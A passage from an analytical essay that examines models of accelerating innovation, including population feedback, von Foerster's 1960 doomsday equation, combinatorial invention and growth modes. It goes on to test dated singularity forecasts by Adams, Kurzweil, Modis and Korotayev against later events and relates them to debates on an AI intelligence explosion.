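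Kremer's second test compares societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, their population densities ranked in the same order as their land areas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out long before. The probability of five places falling into that order by chance is 1 in 120. But the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, so the number of inventors may not explain the pattern.

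Korotayev and his colleagues proposed a version in which population takes time to catch up with technology. Heylighen gives their equations as dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT, where N is population, T is the level of technology and bT is the number of people it can support. As long as N stays close to bT, the equations reduce to dN/dt = cN², the same rule as Kremer's. The model accounts for over 99 percent of the variation in world population between 500 BCE and 1962.

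This mechanism could also explain why the intervals between human milestones shrink by a constant factor. Suppose each milestone takes the same number of person-years (people multiplied by the years they live). If population follows C/(t* − t), the person-years in an interval equal C times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the time left until t* shrinks. That factor is therefore the same for every interval, so the intervals themselves shrink by it. It would also explain why population grew by about the same factor from one milestone to the next, a regularity that Korotayev (2022) traces to Kapitza and Fomin.

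With Panov's factor of 2.67 and a C of 179 billion, a value fitted to world population in 1960, each milestone takes about 180 billion person-years. The milestones on Modis's list since the Industrial Revolution took 100 to 180 billion each. Both lists are therefore roughly consistent with a constant rate of invention per person, at least in the centuries with population counts.

### The doomsday equation

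The figure of 179 billion comes from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* in November 1960. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with its environment. From 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, they obtained

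N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is practically the simple hyperbola. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

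Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the predicted date stayed roughly the same over the centuries, which Kelly thought was impossible for such dates. For a million years ago, the formula gives a population of about 200,000, close to Kremer's figure. But it also gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, before the Big Bang.

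*Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* gives an R² of 0.996 for the curve from the year 1000 to 1970. The billions of people added near the end of this period dominate that figure, so it can be high even if the curve has large percentage errors in earlier centuries.

Yakovenko (2025) finds in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that a hyperbola fits population growth only from about 1700. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years, and then growth gradually sped up. He describes both periods with dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where N is the population. The exponential term, N/T, dominates below 390 million people, and the hyperbolic term, N²/C, dominates above that. If growth had continued to follow this equation, there would now be about 0.8 billion people, and the singularity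 would come in the year 3130. Instead, growth became about four times as fast around 1700, which moved the projected singularity to 2030.

Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This explanation fits the nineteenth century better than the eighteenth, when few people outside Britain relied on coal and much of the world's population growth took place in China. Population estimates for early periods are also rough. Those for the year 1 range from 170 to 400 million people, so the shape of the curve before 1700 depends partly on whose figures one uses.

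The table compares the 1960 formula with what happened next.

| Decade | Population at the start, formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000s | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010s | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

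Population growth peaked in 1963, at about 2.3 percent according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). During the 1970s, it fell below the rate the hyperbola required. But the total population was already above the curve, so it did not drop below it until about 1993. Some authors therefore date the departure from the curve to around 1970, and others to the early 1990s. For the start of 2026, the formula gave over 200 billion people, while the true figure was a little over eight billion.

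The date passed without incident. Life.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему «конец света» 13 ноября 2026 года не наступил* (2026) reports that researchers in Vienna marked it with a conference on the failed doomsday prediction and the limits of mathematical models. In Gibbs's article, Cohen says the prediction failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline that mirrors the earlier rise. This forecast is already hard to defend, since the United Nations estimated a population of about 8.2 billion for 2024 and expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the second half of the century. Yakovenko calculated the height of the peak by fitting a curve to earlier population growth, a method that does not account for how many children people will want.

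Kremer's feedback may still work in one direction, with more people producing more inventions, but better technology no longer leads to more people, because birth rates fall as incomes rise. Kremer allows for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population adjusts slowly, income gradually rises and growth eventually declines. Heylighen suggests that hyperbolic growth has shifted from the number of people to their "human potential", as better health and education make each person more inventive. He admits that this is hard to quantify, and the measured decline in results per researcher is evidence against it.

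### Combining existing parts

Another feedback does not require population growth. Most inventions combine things that already exist, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of things. Four items can form 11 groups of two or more, ten can form 1,013, and twenty more than a million.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the adjacent possible. He and the mathematicians Mike Steel and Wim Hordijk studied its growth in *Dynamics of a Birth–Death Process Based on Combinatorial Innovation* (2020). In its basic form, the equation of this "theory of the adjacent possible" is

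M(t + 1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i).

M is the number of items, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them, and αᵢ is the share of those groups that yields something new in one time step. The sum runs over all group sizes from 1 to M, and a group of one stands for modifying a single item.

As a simple example, suppose a society starts with ten items, and every group of two or more items has a one-in-a-million chance each year of producing a new one.

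| Items | Possible groups | Average wait for the next item | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,013 | 987 years | 0 |
| 11 | 2,036 | 491 years | 987 |
| 12 | 4,083 | 245 years | 1,478 |
| 13 | 8,178 | 122 years | 1,723 |
| 15 | 32,752 | 31 years | 1,907 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 1 year | 1,966 |
| 25 | 33,554,406 | 11 days | 1,968 |

No invention appears for almost a thousand years. The first five take 1,907 years and the next ten take about 61, even though people have become no cleverer and the chance of success has stayed the same.

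Each new item roughly doubles the number of possible combinations and so halves the wait for the next item. The intervals therefore shrink geometrically, as they do in the milestone lists. Combination is a second simple mechanism, besides population growth, that could produce this pattern. It could in principle apply to genes as well as tools.

The example makes this look easier than it is, because it gives a group of fifteen items the same chance of success as a pair. Kauffman and his colleagues assume that larger groups succeed less often. If each additional item in a group makes success a hundred times less likely, doubling the rate of invention eventually takes about 70 new items instead of one. The intervals between milestones would then halve only if an author counted every seventieth item as a milestone.

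The outcome is also very sensitive to loss. If people in the example forget 1 percent of their items each year, a society with 17 items loses them faster than it replaces them, while one with 18 gains them at an increasing rate. The model can therefore account for both stagnation and explosive growth, but we would have to measure the chances to predict which to expect.

In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined things in the same way for at least 200,000 years and that a sudden take-off was bound to come eventually, without a special cause in the eighteenth century. But the date of the take-off depends on the constants they chose, and the argument does not explain why it began in Britain.

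Patent records confirm that inventors mostly recombine existing technologies. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), Hyejin Youn and colleagues examined American patents from 1790 to 2010 using the patent office's technology codes. They found that new combinations made up a roughly constant share of patents, so the number of combinations people actually tried grew in step with the number of patents, far more slowly than the numbers in the table.

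The economist Martin Weitzman suggested in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that people may have an almost unlimited supply of possible ideas but only limited time and money to develop them. Once possibilities are plentiful, growth depends on that time and money, and adding more possibilities makes little difference.

### Separate growth modes

All these accounts explain a smooth curve by a single process. The economist Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead divides human history into three growth modes, which are foraging, farming and industry. The world economy grew at a steady exponential rate within each mode, and rare changes in the way people lived moved it to a much faster rate. In Hanson's figures, output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years among foragers and every 900 years among farmers, and has doubled about every 15 years under industry.

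Such a sequence of growth modes can look hyperbolic over a long period. Foraging and farming each multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. If every mode lasts about the same number of doublings, and output doubles many times faster in each mode than in the one before, then each mode is also many times shorter than the last. On a chart with few early data points, a line through these steps would look like a nearly smooth hyperbola.

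The two accounts differ most clearly in the middle of a mode. Kremer's hyperbola implies that the growth rate rose throughout the age of farming, whereas Hanson expects it to have stayed level. The averages of 0.08 and 0.06 percent from Kremer's own table favour Hanson. The recent past does too, since a hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the world economy grew by almost 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown more slowly since.

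The transitions are a weaker part of Hanson's case. In Kremer's table, population growth rises from about 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century to 0.33 percent after 1700, 0.58 percent after 1800 and 0.8 percent after 1875, with interruptions. This rise was quick compared with the length of the farming age but not very abrupt, and Hanson found the transition to industry smoother than the one to farming. His account is also more flexible in fitting the data, because each growth mode adds its own growth rate and starting date, while a simple hyperbola has only two constants.

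Hanson's and Kremer's evidence is also less independent than it looks, because both rely on much the same rough population estimates. Hanson used a series of world output by the economist Brad DeLong, who relied largely on Kremer's population figures. For the long period without income data, DeLong estimated income from population growth, using a relation that held between about 1850 and 1950.

Hanson cannot specify in advance a feedback that would produce either steady growth within a mode or a jump between modes. He describes when the pace changed and by how much. The changes to farming and to industry would need separate explanations, and a third change might never come.

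### Why the process might slow down

LePoire combines acceleration and slowing in one equation. Let y be the fraction of its final level of complexity that a system has reached, and y′ the growth of y per unit of time. The hyperbolic rule is y′ = ky², and the logistic rule is y′ = ky(1 − y). His combination is y′ = k[y(1 − y)]², in which growth is nearly hyperbolic while y is small and levels off as y approaches 1.

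The ceiling has little effect at first. When the system is 1 percent of the way to the ceiling, the extra factor lowers its growth by only 2 percent compared with the hyperbola. The reduction is 19 percent at a tenth of the way and 75 percent at the halfway point. Percentage growth peaks when the system is a third of the way up, while the amount added per year peaks at the halfway point. The years of greatest absolute change could therefore still be ahead when percentage growth starts to fall.

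LePoire expects large S-curves to contain smaller ones. In his history of fundamental physics, about seven subfields each go through a slow start, a steady middle and a slow end. The first, from Galileo's laws of motion to the mathematics of the eighteenth century, lasted about 150 years and produced tools that quantum mechanics later needed. He admits that nobody knows why there are seven. His equation assumes a ceiling, so it can't be evidence that innovation will slow. That evidence has to come from actual limits, and he names the supply of energy and the speed of learning.

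Growth in energy use has a certain but distant limit. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it rises about tenfold each century. In about 400 years, it would equal all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Exponential growth at that rate could not continue much beyond that point, and hyperbolic growth would have to end even sooner. This limit does not mean that innovation must slow this century, because many inventions save energy.

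Learning may be a tighter constraint. Every generation starts from nothing and has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. The economist Benjamin Jones found in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that American inventors were making their first inventions later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. The old knowledge that helps produce new knowledge in Kurzweil's feedback loop therefore also takes longer to learn as it accumulates. Panov adds, in LePoire's summary, that new technologies and ways of living have to be shown to work in practice. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes about ten years, however quickly chemists can design it.

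Slower population growth is the only one of these limits that has clearly arrived. The world's birth rate is less than half what it was in 1960. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones modeled economies in which people are the source of ideas and the population shrinks permanently. In these models, new ideas arrive ever more slowly and living standards level off.

So far, rich countries have made up for slower population growth by putting more people and money into research. American research effort has grown far faster than the US population. Poorer countries still have many talented people without the education or money to do research, so the number of researchers worldwide could keep growing for decades after the population stops growing. But the share of people who work in research cannot rise indefinitely.

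## Forecasts drawn from the pattern and their use in the debate on AI

Since 1909, authors have been calculating when the acceleration of innovation would reach a limit and stop. Several of the years they named have already passed.

### Henry Adams's square-root rule

Adams put no date on his law of acceleration in 1904, but he gave two in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He borrowed the word "phase" from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and argued that human thought also passes suddenly from one phase to another.

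Adams first compared history to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it within hours and flew off again. This would mean that humanity had already passed its fastest point. He rejected the comparison because society had sped up far more than any comet. By his estimate, its force had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase. He therefore turned to electricity and assumed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the one before. Each phase's length in years is then the square root of the previous phase's length.

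| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

Thought would then reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams was unsure when the Mechanical Phase had ended, so he also tried the year 2000. With that date, the last two phases would last 20 and 4.5 years, and the series would end in about 2025.

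The rule's basic flaw is that its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years. In months, the same period is 3,600, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. In centuries, it is three, whose square root is about 1.7 centuries, so the Electric Phase would last until about 2073. The phases also never shrink to nothing, because repeated square roots approach one. Phases of about two years and 17 months would follow the four-year phase, and eventually there would be an endless series of phases lasting about a year each. Adams's series ends in 1921 only because he named no phase after the Ethereal one.

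Adams did not insist on the result. He thought that a very long stationary period might follow, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, and he invited physicists to try other values. Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, reports that some critics think Adams never meant the book containing the essay to be taken seriously. Korotayev nevertheless treats the essay as the earliest attempt to calculate a singularity from human history, and notes that Adams's date of 2025 is close to his own date of 2027. Adams's rule gives a different answer if time is measured in months instead of years, so the closeness can only be a coincidence.

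### The dates and how their authors reached them

The table lists the main forecasts in order of publication. Sergey Grinchenko is a Russian researcher whose date Korotayev reports.

| Author | Published | Date | Method | Expected event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 or about 2025 | Each phase lasts the square root of the last | Thought reaches its limit |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 | Series of evolutionary turning points | Evolution starts to slow |
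| Schmidhuber | 2003 to 2007 | About 2040 | Intervals halve | History converges |
| Panov | 2005 | 2004 | Time left shrinks by a constant factor | The old pattern ends |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | Computing power per dollar | Machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence |
| Korotayev | 2018 | 2027 and 2029 | Hyperbolas fitted to milestone rates | Innovation slows around this time |
| Modis | 2020 | About 2033 | Logistic curve | Next milestone |
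| Modis | 2025 and 2026 | 2050 to 2052 | Logistic curve with AI added | Next milestone |

Grinchenko published his date twenty years after it had passed. Panov published his a year after it had passed, although he had presented his calculations at a Moscow seminar in November 2003. Neither date can fail in the way an ordinary forecast can. According to Korotayev, the political scientist Rein Taagepera also found a singularity date, 2005, in the world output figures available in 1976, and Korotayev and his colleagues later found the same year in newer figures. Taagepera's date was a real forecast when he made it. He would have known that the world economy could not become infinite in 2005, and it did not, so the result shows only that output had left the curve before then.

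Schmidhuber's forecast is easier to check because it includes steps on the way to 2040. In *The New AI* he expected a "2015 upheaval (if any)" in computing. He repeated the date in 2006, reasoning that the next radical change should come a quarter of a century after the World Wide Web, half the previous interval. He also expected some computers to match a human brain in raw computing power by then. On his longer list of historic events, which has a slightly different timetable, he placed the next point around 2020.

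AI did change radically in this period. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, transformed image recognition in 2012, beat a leading Go professional in 2016 and reached the general public as chatbots in 2022. Schmidhuber deserves some credit for looking to machine learning, and a type of network he had helped to invent was used in commercial speech recognition by 2015. But he expected the upheaval to come from universal learning algorithms and from programs that rewrite themselves after proving that the change is useful, and those methods played almost no part in these advances. The timing is harder to judge, because a supporter could choose any of the three events as the predicted upheaval, and Schmidhuber had given two dates five years apart.

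His later dates leave less room for choice. The next points on his scale are 2030 and 2035. A margin of error of 10 percent of the time left until 2040 is one year either way for the first and six months for the second.

### Where Kurzweil's 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's date has nothing to do with his milestone chart. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he calculated it from the price of computing.

1. He assumed that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to match one human brain. Ten billion brains then come to 10²⁶.
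2. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s.
3. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second each year.
4. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he considered it enough for a profound break in history.

The forecast depends mostly on the second step. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy the computing power of one brain by around 2020. To rise from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double 33 times in 25 years, or once every nine months. Graphics processors have doubled in performance per dollar only about every two and a half years. At that rate, 33 doublings would take more than 80 years, moving the date from 2045 to the early twenty-second century. Better software or larger budgets, which the calculation leaves out, could bring the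 date forward again.

The first and last steps depend on judgement. Nobody knows whether 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to match a human brain, and computing capacity does not produce intelligence without suitable software. Kurzweil could also have set the threshold at a thousand times human capacity instead of a billion, which would have moved his date about fifteen years earlier at his rate of doubling.

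Korotayev points out that Kurzweil never extrapolated the milestone curve, and that doing so would have given him a singularity date of 2029. By coincidence, Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI for the same year. People who cite the milestone chart as evidence for 2045 or 2029 are combining two arguments that Kurzweil made separately.

### What a singularity date means

Korotayev does not expect anything unprecedented in 2027 or 2029. He bases this on the population curve of von Foerster and his colleagues. He takes their formula to mean that a centuries-old pattern was about to end, and it did end about fifty years before the date they had calculated. He thinks innovation in general has also begun to slow, and he gives 1973 as the turning point for both population and world output.

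A hyperbola that rises to infinity must stop fitting the data before it gets there, so a break was predictable. Taken literally, one of Korotayev's two formulas implies a major innovation about every thirteen months by October 2026, and the other implies one about every six weeks. No list has nearly that many. Milestones would fall behind the hyperbola even if they kept arriving at the rate they had reached in 2000, or if that rate doubled every fifty years, so the break does not by itself mean that innovation is slowing down.

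The milestone lists provide little support for a turn in 1973. Panov's list has consecutive milestones in 1950 and 1991, 41 years apart, and Korotayev's formula for that list gives about the same interval. On Modis's list, the corresponding interval is 45 years, slightly longer than the calculated 38 or 39. But because Korotayev chose the singularity date to fit these intervals, the match cannot rule out a slowdown either. He bases his case for 1973 on population, output and separate studies of innovation, such as Huebner's disputed count.

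LePoire's interpretation is milder. In a passage that Korotayev quotes, LePoire notes that a system at the midpoint of a logistic curve has made only half of its discoveries. He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilisation), so the second half of the curve should contain three more. The next might combine people with biotechnology and computers. On this view, much change is still to come, but it will not keep accelerating.

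The historian Akop Nazaretyan, by contrast, took the date as a sign of a transition deeper than those brought by farming and modern industry. He wrote that researchers working independently had extended the hyperbola and nearly all found that it becomes vertical around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev objects that none of the three researchers Nazaretyan relied on found this. Snooks did not calculate a singularity date, Kurzweil did not extend the curve, and Panov's date was 2004.

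Nazaretyan could still be right that something momentous is near, but the formula cannot show what it is. The formula uses only the dates of past milestones, so each author has to decide whether infinity stands for a catastrophe, a new form of intelligence or a gentle slowdown.

### Modis puts his curves to the test

Modis is one of the few people in this field who have checked their own forecasts. In 2002 he fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the same milestones, and in an update dated 2020 he compared both with what had happened since. The exponential implied new milestones of cosmic importance in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic implied that the next would come in about 2033. He concluded that there was no need for the idea of a singularity.

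The three dates come from the shrinking intervals of his exponential, counted from the Internet in 1995. Infinitely many milestones would then have occurred by about 2020, so the literal exponential has failed. That failure was mathematically certain whether or not the logistic was right.

The curves can be compared by how closely they predicted the next milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis accepted AI as a milestone of 2023. He noted that it had come ten years earlier than he had expected and refitted the logistic curve.

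| Curve | Next milestone after 1995 | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2008 | 15 years too early |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012 | 11 years too early |
| Modis's logistic | 2033 | 10 years too late |

The actual interval was 28 years. The logistic forecast of 38 years was the closest, but its error was only about a year smaller than that of the hyperbola, which gave about 17. The logistic's lead is somewhat larger when the errors are measured as proportions. A single interval that falls between two forecasts does not clearly favor either, and it does not confirm that complexity has reached its peak.

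The result also depends on Modis's decision that nothing between 1995 and 2023 was important enough to be a milestone. A defender of the exponential could propose the smartphone for 2008, since Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. Gene editing with CRISPR, which biologists developed from 2012 onwards, could be the milestone for 2015. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, dates from 2017 and could be the one for 2018. All three choices are debatable, but so is Modis's modern physics milestone, which combines the telephone, the car and the aeroplane. With the three additions, the exponential would have passed its test with errors of no more than three years.

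The latest table by Modis worsens the problem by grouping AI, big data and social media as a single milestone dated 2023. Facebook already had a billion users by 2012. If Modis averaged the dates of the three developments, as he does within other clusters, the milestone would move back by several years. It would then be closer to the first date forecast by the exponential and further from the first forecast by the logistic.

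The content of the forecast has also changed. In 2020 he thought the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. After AI became a milestone of its own, he moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the next one and added neuroscience and quantum computing. He now dates that milestone to 2052 using all the entries in his data, or 2050 using only the major ones. He expects the following two between 2085 and 2092 and between 2142 and 2163, so the intervals lengthen from about 28 years to about 38 and then to more than 55.

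A forecast of this kind can fail only if Modis or someone else states beforehand what would count as a milestone and how early or late it could arrive. If a major innovation arrived in 2038, he could call it premature and refit the curve, as he did with AI, or assign it to a cluster centred on 2050. If nothing seemed important enough by 2060, he could assign some underrated innovation to that cluster. He could do this without being dishonest, because the date of a cluster is an average, which nobody can calculate until the later events have taken place.

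A fairer test would be to ask a panel in 2050, whose members had never seen the curves, to name the most important innovations since 1995. Researchers could then compare the dates of those innovations with forecasts made today. One or two intervals would probably not be enough to distinguish a logistic curve from steady innovation; the intervals would have to keep lengthening into the next century.

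Modis has a second argument for a decline, which does not depend on how he groups events. He fits a logistic curve to world population and finds that the yearly increase peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity. People take about that long to grow up and begin to contribute, so he suggests that slower population growth leads to less innovation a generation later. Modis says this does not prove causation. The argument also requires innovation to depend on the yearly increase in population rather than on its size. If each person has some chance of inventing something, as Kremer assumed, the number of inventions per year should keep rising until the population falls.

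Modis nevertheless draws advice from the curve. He thinks people thrive while complexity is increasing, and he recommends slower living and lower consumption to make the peak last longer. His recommendation relies on a correlation he found between the steepness of logistic curves and the height of their ceilings, but a correlation among finished curves does not show that a society can raise its ceiling by deliberately slowing down.

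### Acceleration and the intelligence explosion

In debates on AI, "singularity" usually refers instead to what the British mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), the AI theorist Eziezer Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that go by the name "singularity". The first, Accelerating Change, which he associated with Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, along curves smooth enough to support dated forecasts. The second, Event Horizon, comes from Vinge and holds that people cannot predict a future shaped by minds smarter than their own. The third is Good's Intelligence Explosion. Yudkowsky observed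 that the moderate versions are compatible but the strong ones contradict each other. If superhuman minds make the future unpredictable, nobody can extend a computing trend to 2099, and if those minds also speed up research, progress will be faster than the trend predicts.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, a discontinuity in human history and superintelligence, or minds so far beyond ours that ordinary measures of intelligence become meaningless. He traces the term "singularity" to black holes rather than to a mathematical curve that reaches infinity. He also distinguishes two outcomes. In one, independent artificial minds surpass people and may threaten them. In the other, people become superintelligent by enhancing themselves with technology. Kurzweil predicts the second, so his forecast gives little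 direct support to warnings about the first.

Milestone lists are relevant to only the first of Eden's three elements, and a person can accept that element without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose theory Eden discusses, measures evolution by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. He accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, but he sees no reason why the next step should matter more than earlier ones.

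An intelligence explosion neither follows from past acceleration nor requires it. Population growth, trade and better communication could have produced all the acceleration in human history, and machines might still never become good at designing machines. And if major inventions had arrived once a century since farming began, a machine that could improve itself would be just as explosive.

Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly improvement gets harder. Suppose a machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each version works twice as fast as the last.

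| Work needed for each redesign | Months for the first four redesigns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the last | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All later redesigns fit within two years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Speed doubles every year |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

The intervals in the first row shrink geometrically, like those in the milestone lists, and reach a singularity two years after the start. But the start is when someone builds a capable enough machine, and the interval between printing and the steam engine has no effect on that. The lists also provide no information about how much harder each redesign will be.

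### Arguments from growth in the past

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. It begins with six epochs, from physics and chemistry through DNA, brains and technology to the merging of people with machines and the spread of intelligence through the universe. The epochs make the next step look like the natural continuation of a very long history, but they provide no rate from which to calculate a date. The forecasts rely mainly on the falling price of computing, which Kurzweil charts from 1939 onwards. These data provide a rate, but they cover a much shorter period and a single group of technologies.

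The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the past more carefully in *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the most influential books on the dangers of AI. He begins with economic growth. A few hundred thousand years ago, he writes, it took humanity about a million years to expand production enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BCE this took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes ninety minutes. He also cites Hanson's estimate that another jump like those to farming and industry would make the economy double about every two weeks.

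The drop to ninety minutes partly reflects Bostrom's choice of measure, the time the economy takes to grow by a fixed amount. That time shrinks even at a constant growth rate, because the same percentage of a larger economy is a larger sum. At 3 percent a year, an economy ten times as large adds the same amount in a tenth of the time. The growth rate has also risen enormously since 5000 BCE, so his point holds, but the figures exaggerate it.

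Bostrom bases his case on possible routes to machine intelligence and on what such a machine could do. He says it does not depend on fitting curves or extending past growth. He uses history to show readers who doubt that growth could ever change dramatically that it has done so before. This is a reasonable use of the record, since two earlier jumps show that a third is possible, although they provide very little evidence about when it would happen.

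In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini criticise the stronger conclusion that continued AI development is bound to change society profoundly. They call people who hold this view transformationalists and their opponents skeptics, and argue that much of the dispute is a philosophical disagreement about technological change. The two sides differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can predict and what path technology normally follows. Fisher and Severini think transformationalists have more to prove, because they need a favourable answer to all of these questions. Belief in an inevitable transformation can also help to bring it about, since companies and governments that expect it will race to be first.

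The milestone argument plots events against dates, which leaves out people's decisions to build something or to stop. Nuclear energy is on Modis's list, yet its share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s, largely because of costs and political choices. Kurzweil would reply that individual projects are unpredictable but the overall trend has continued through wars and depressions. The trend in computing did continue through them, but companies kept paying for it because faster chips were profitable. Its past steadiness does not show that it would continue if they stopped paying.

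### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

By 2026 the dispute was about current research rather than the distant future. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and pointed out that results on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat.

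The two claims may be compatible. AI systems can take over a growing share of the work in an AI company while each further improvement requires more work than the last, as in the second and third rows of the table above. AI would then be contributing to its own improvement, but progress would not be explosive. To find out which row applies, researchers would have to measure how much AI shortens the time to a given improvement, and whether that saving grows from one generation of models to the next.

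The milestone curve is far too coarse to show whether AI research is now compounding or has stalled. Its latest complete interval lasted 28 years, while the dispute concerns changes over a year or two. Modis's list already includes AI as one entry, which would be the same in either case. Korotayev's singularity dates of 2027 and 2029 do not help either, because he calculated them from a series of events ending with the Internet, and the development of neural networks did not affect the result.
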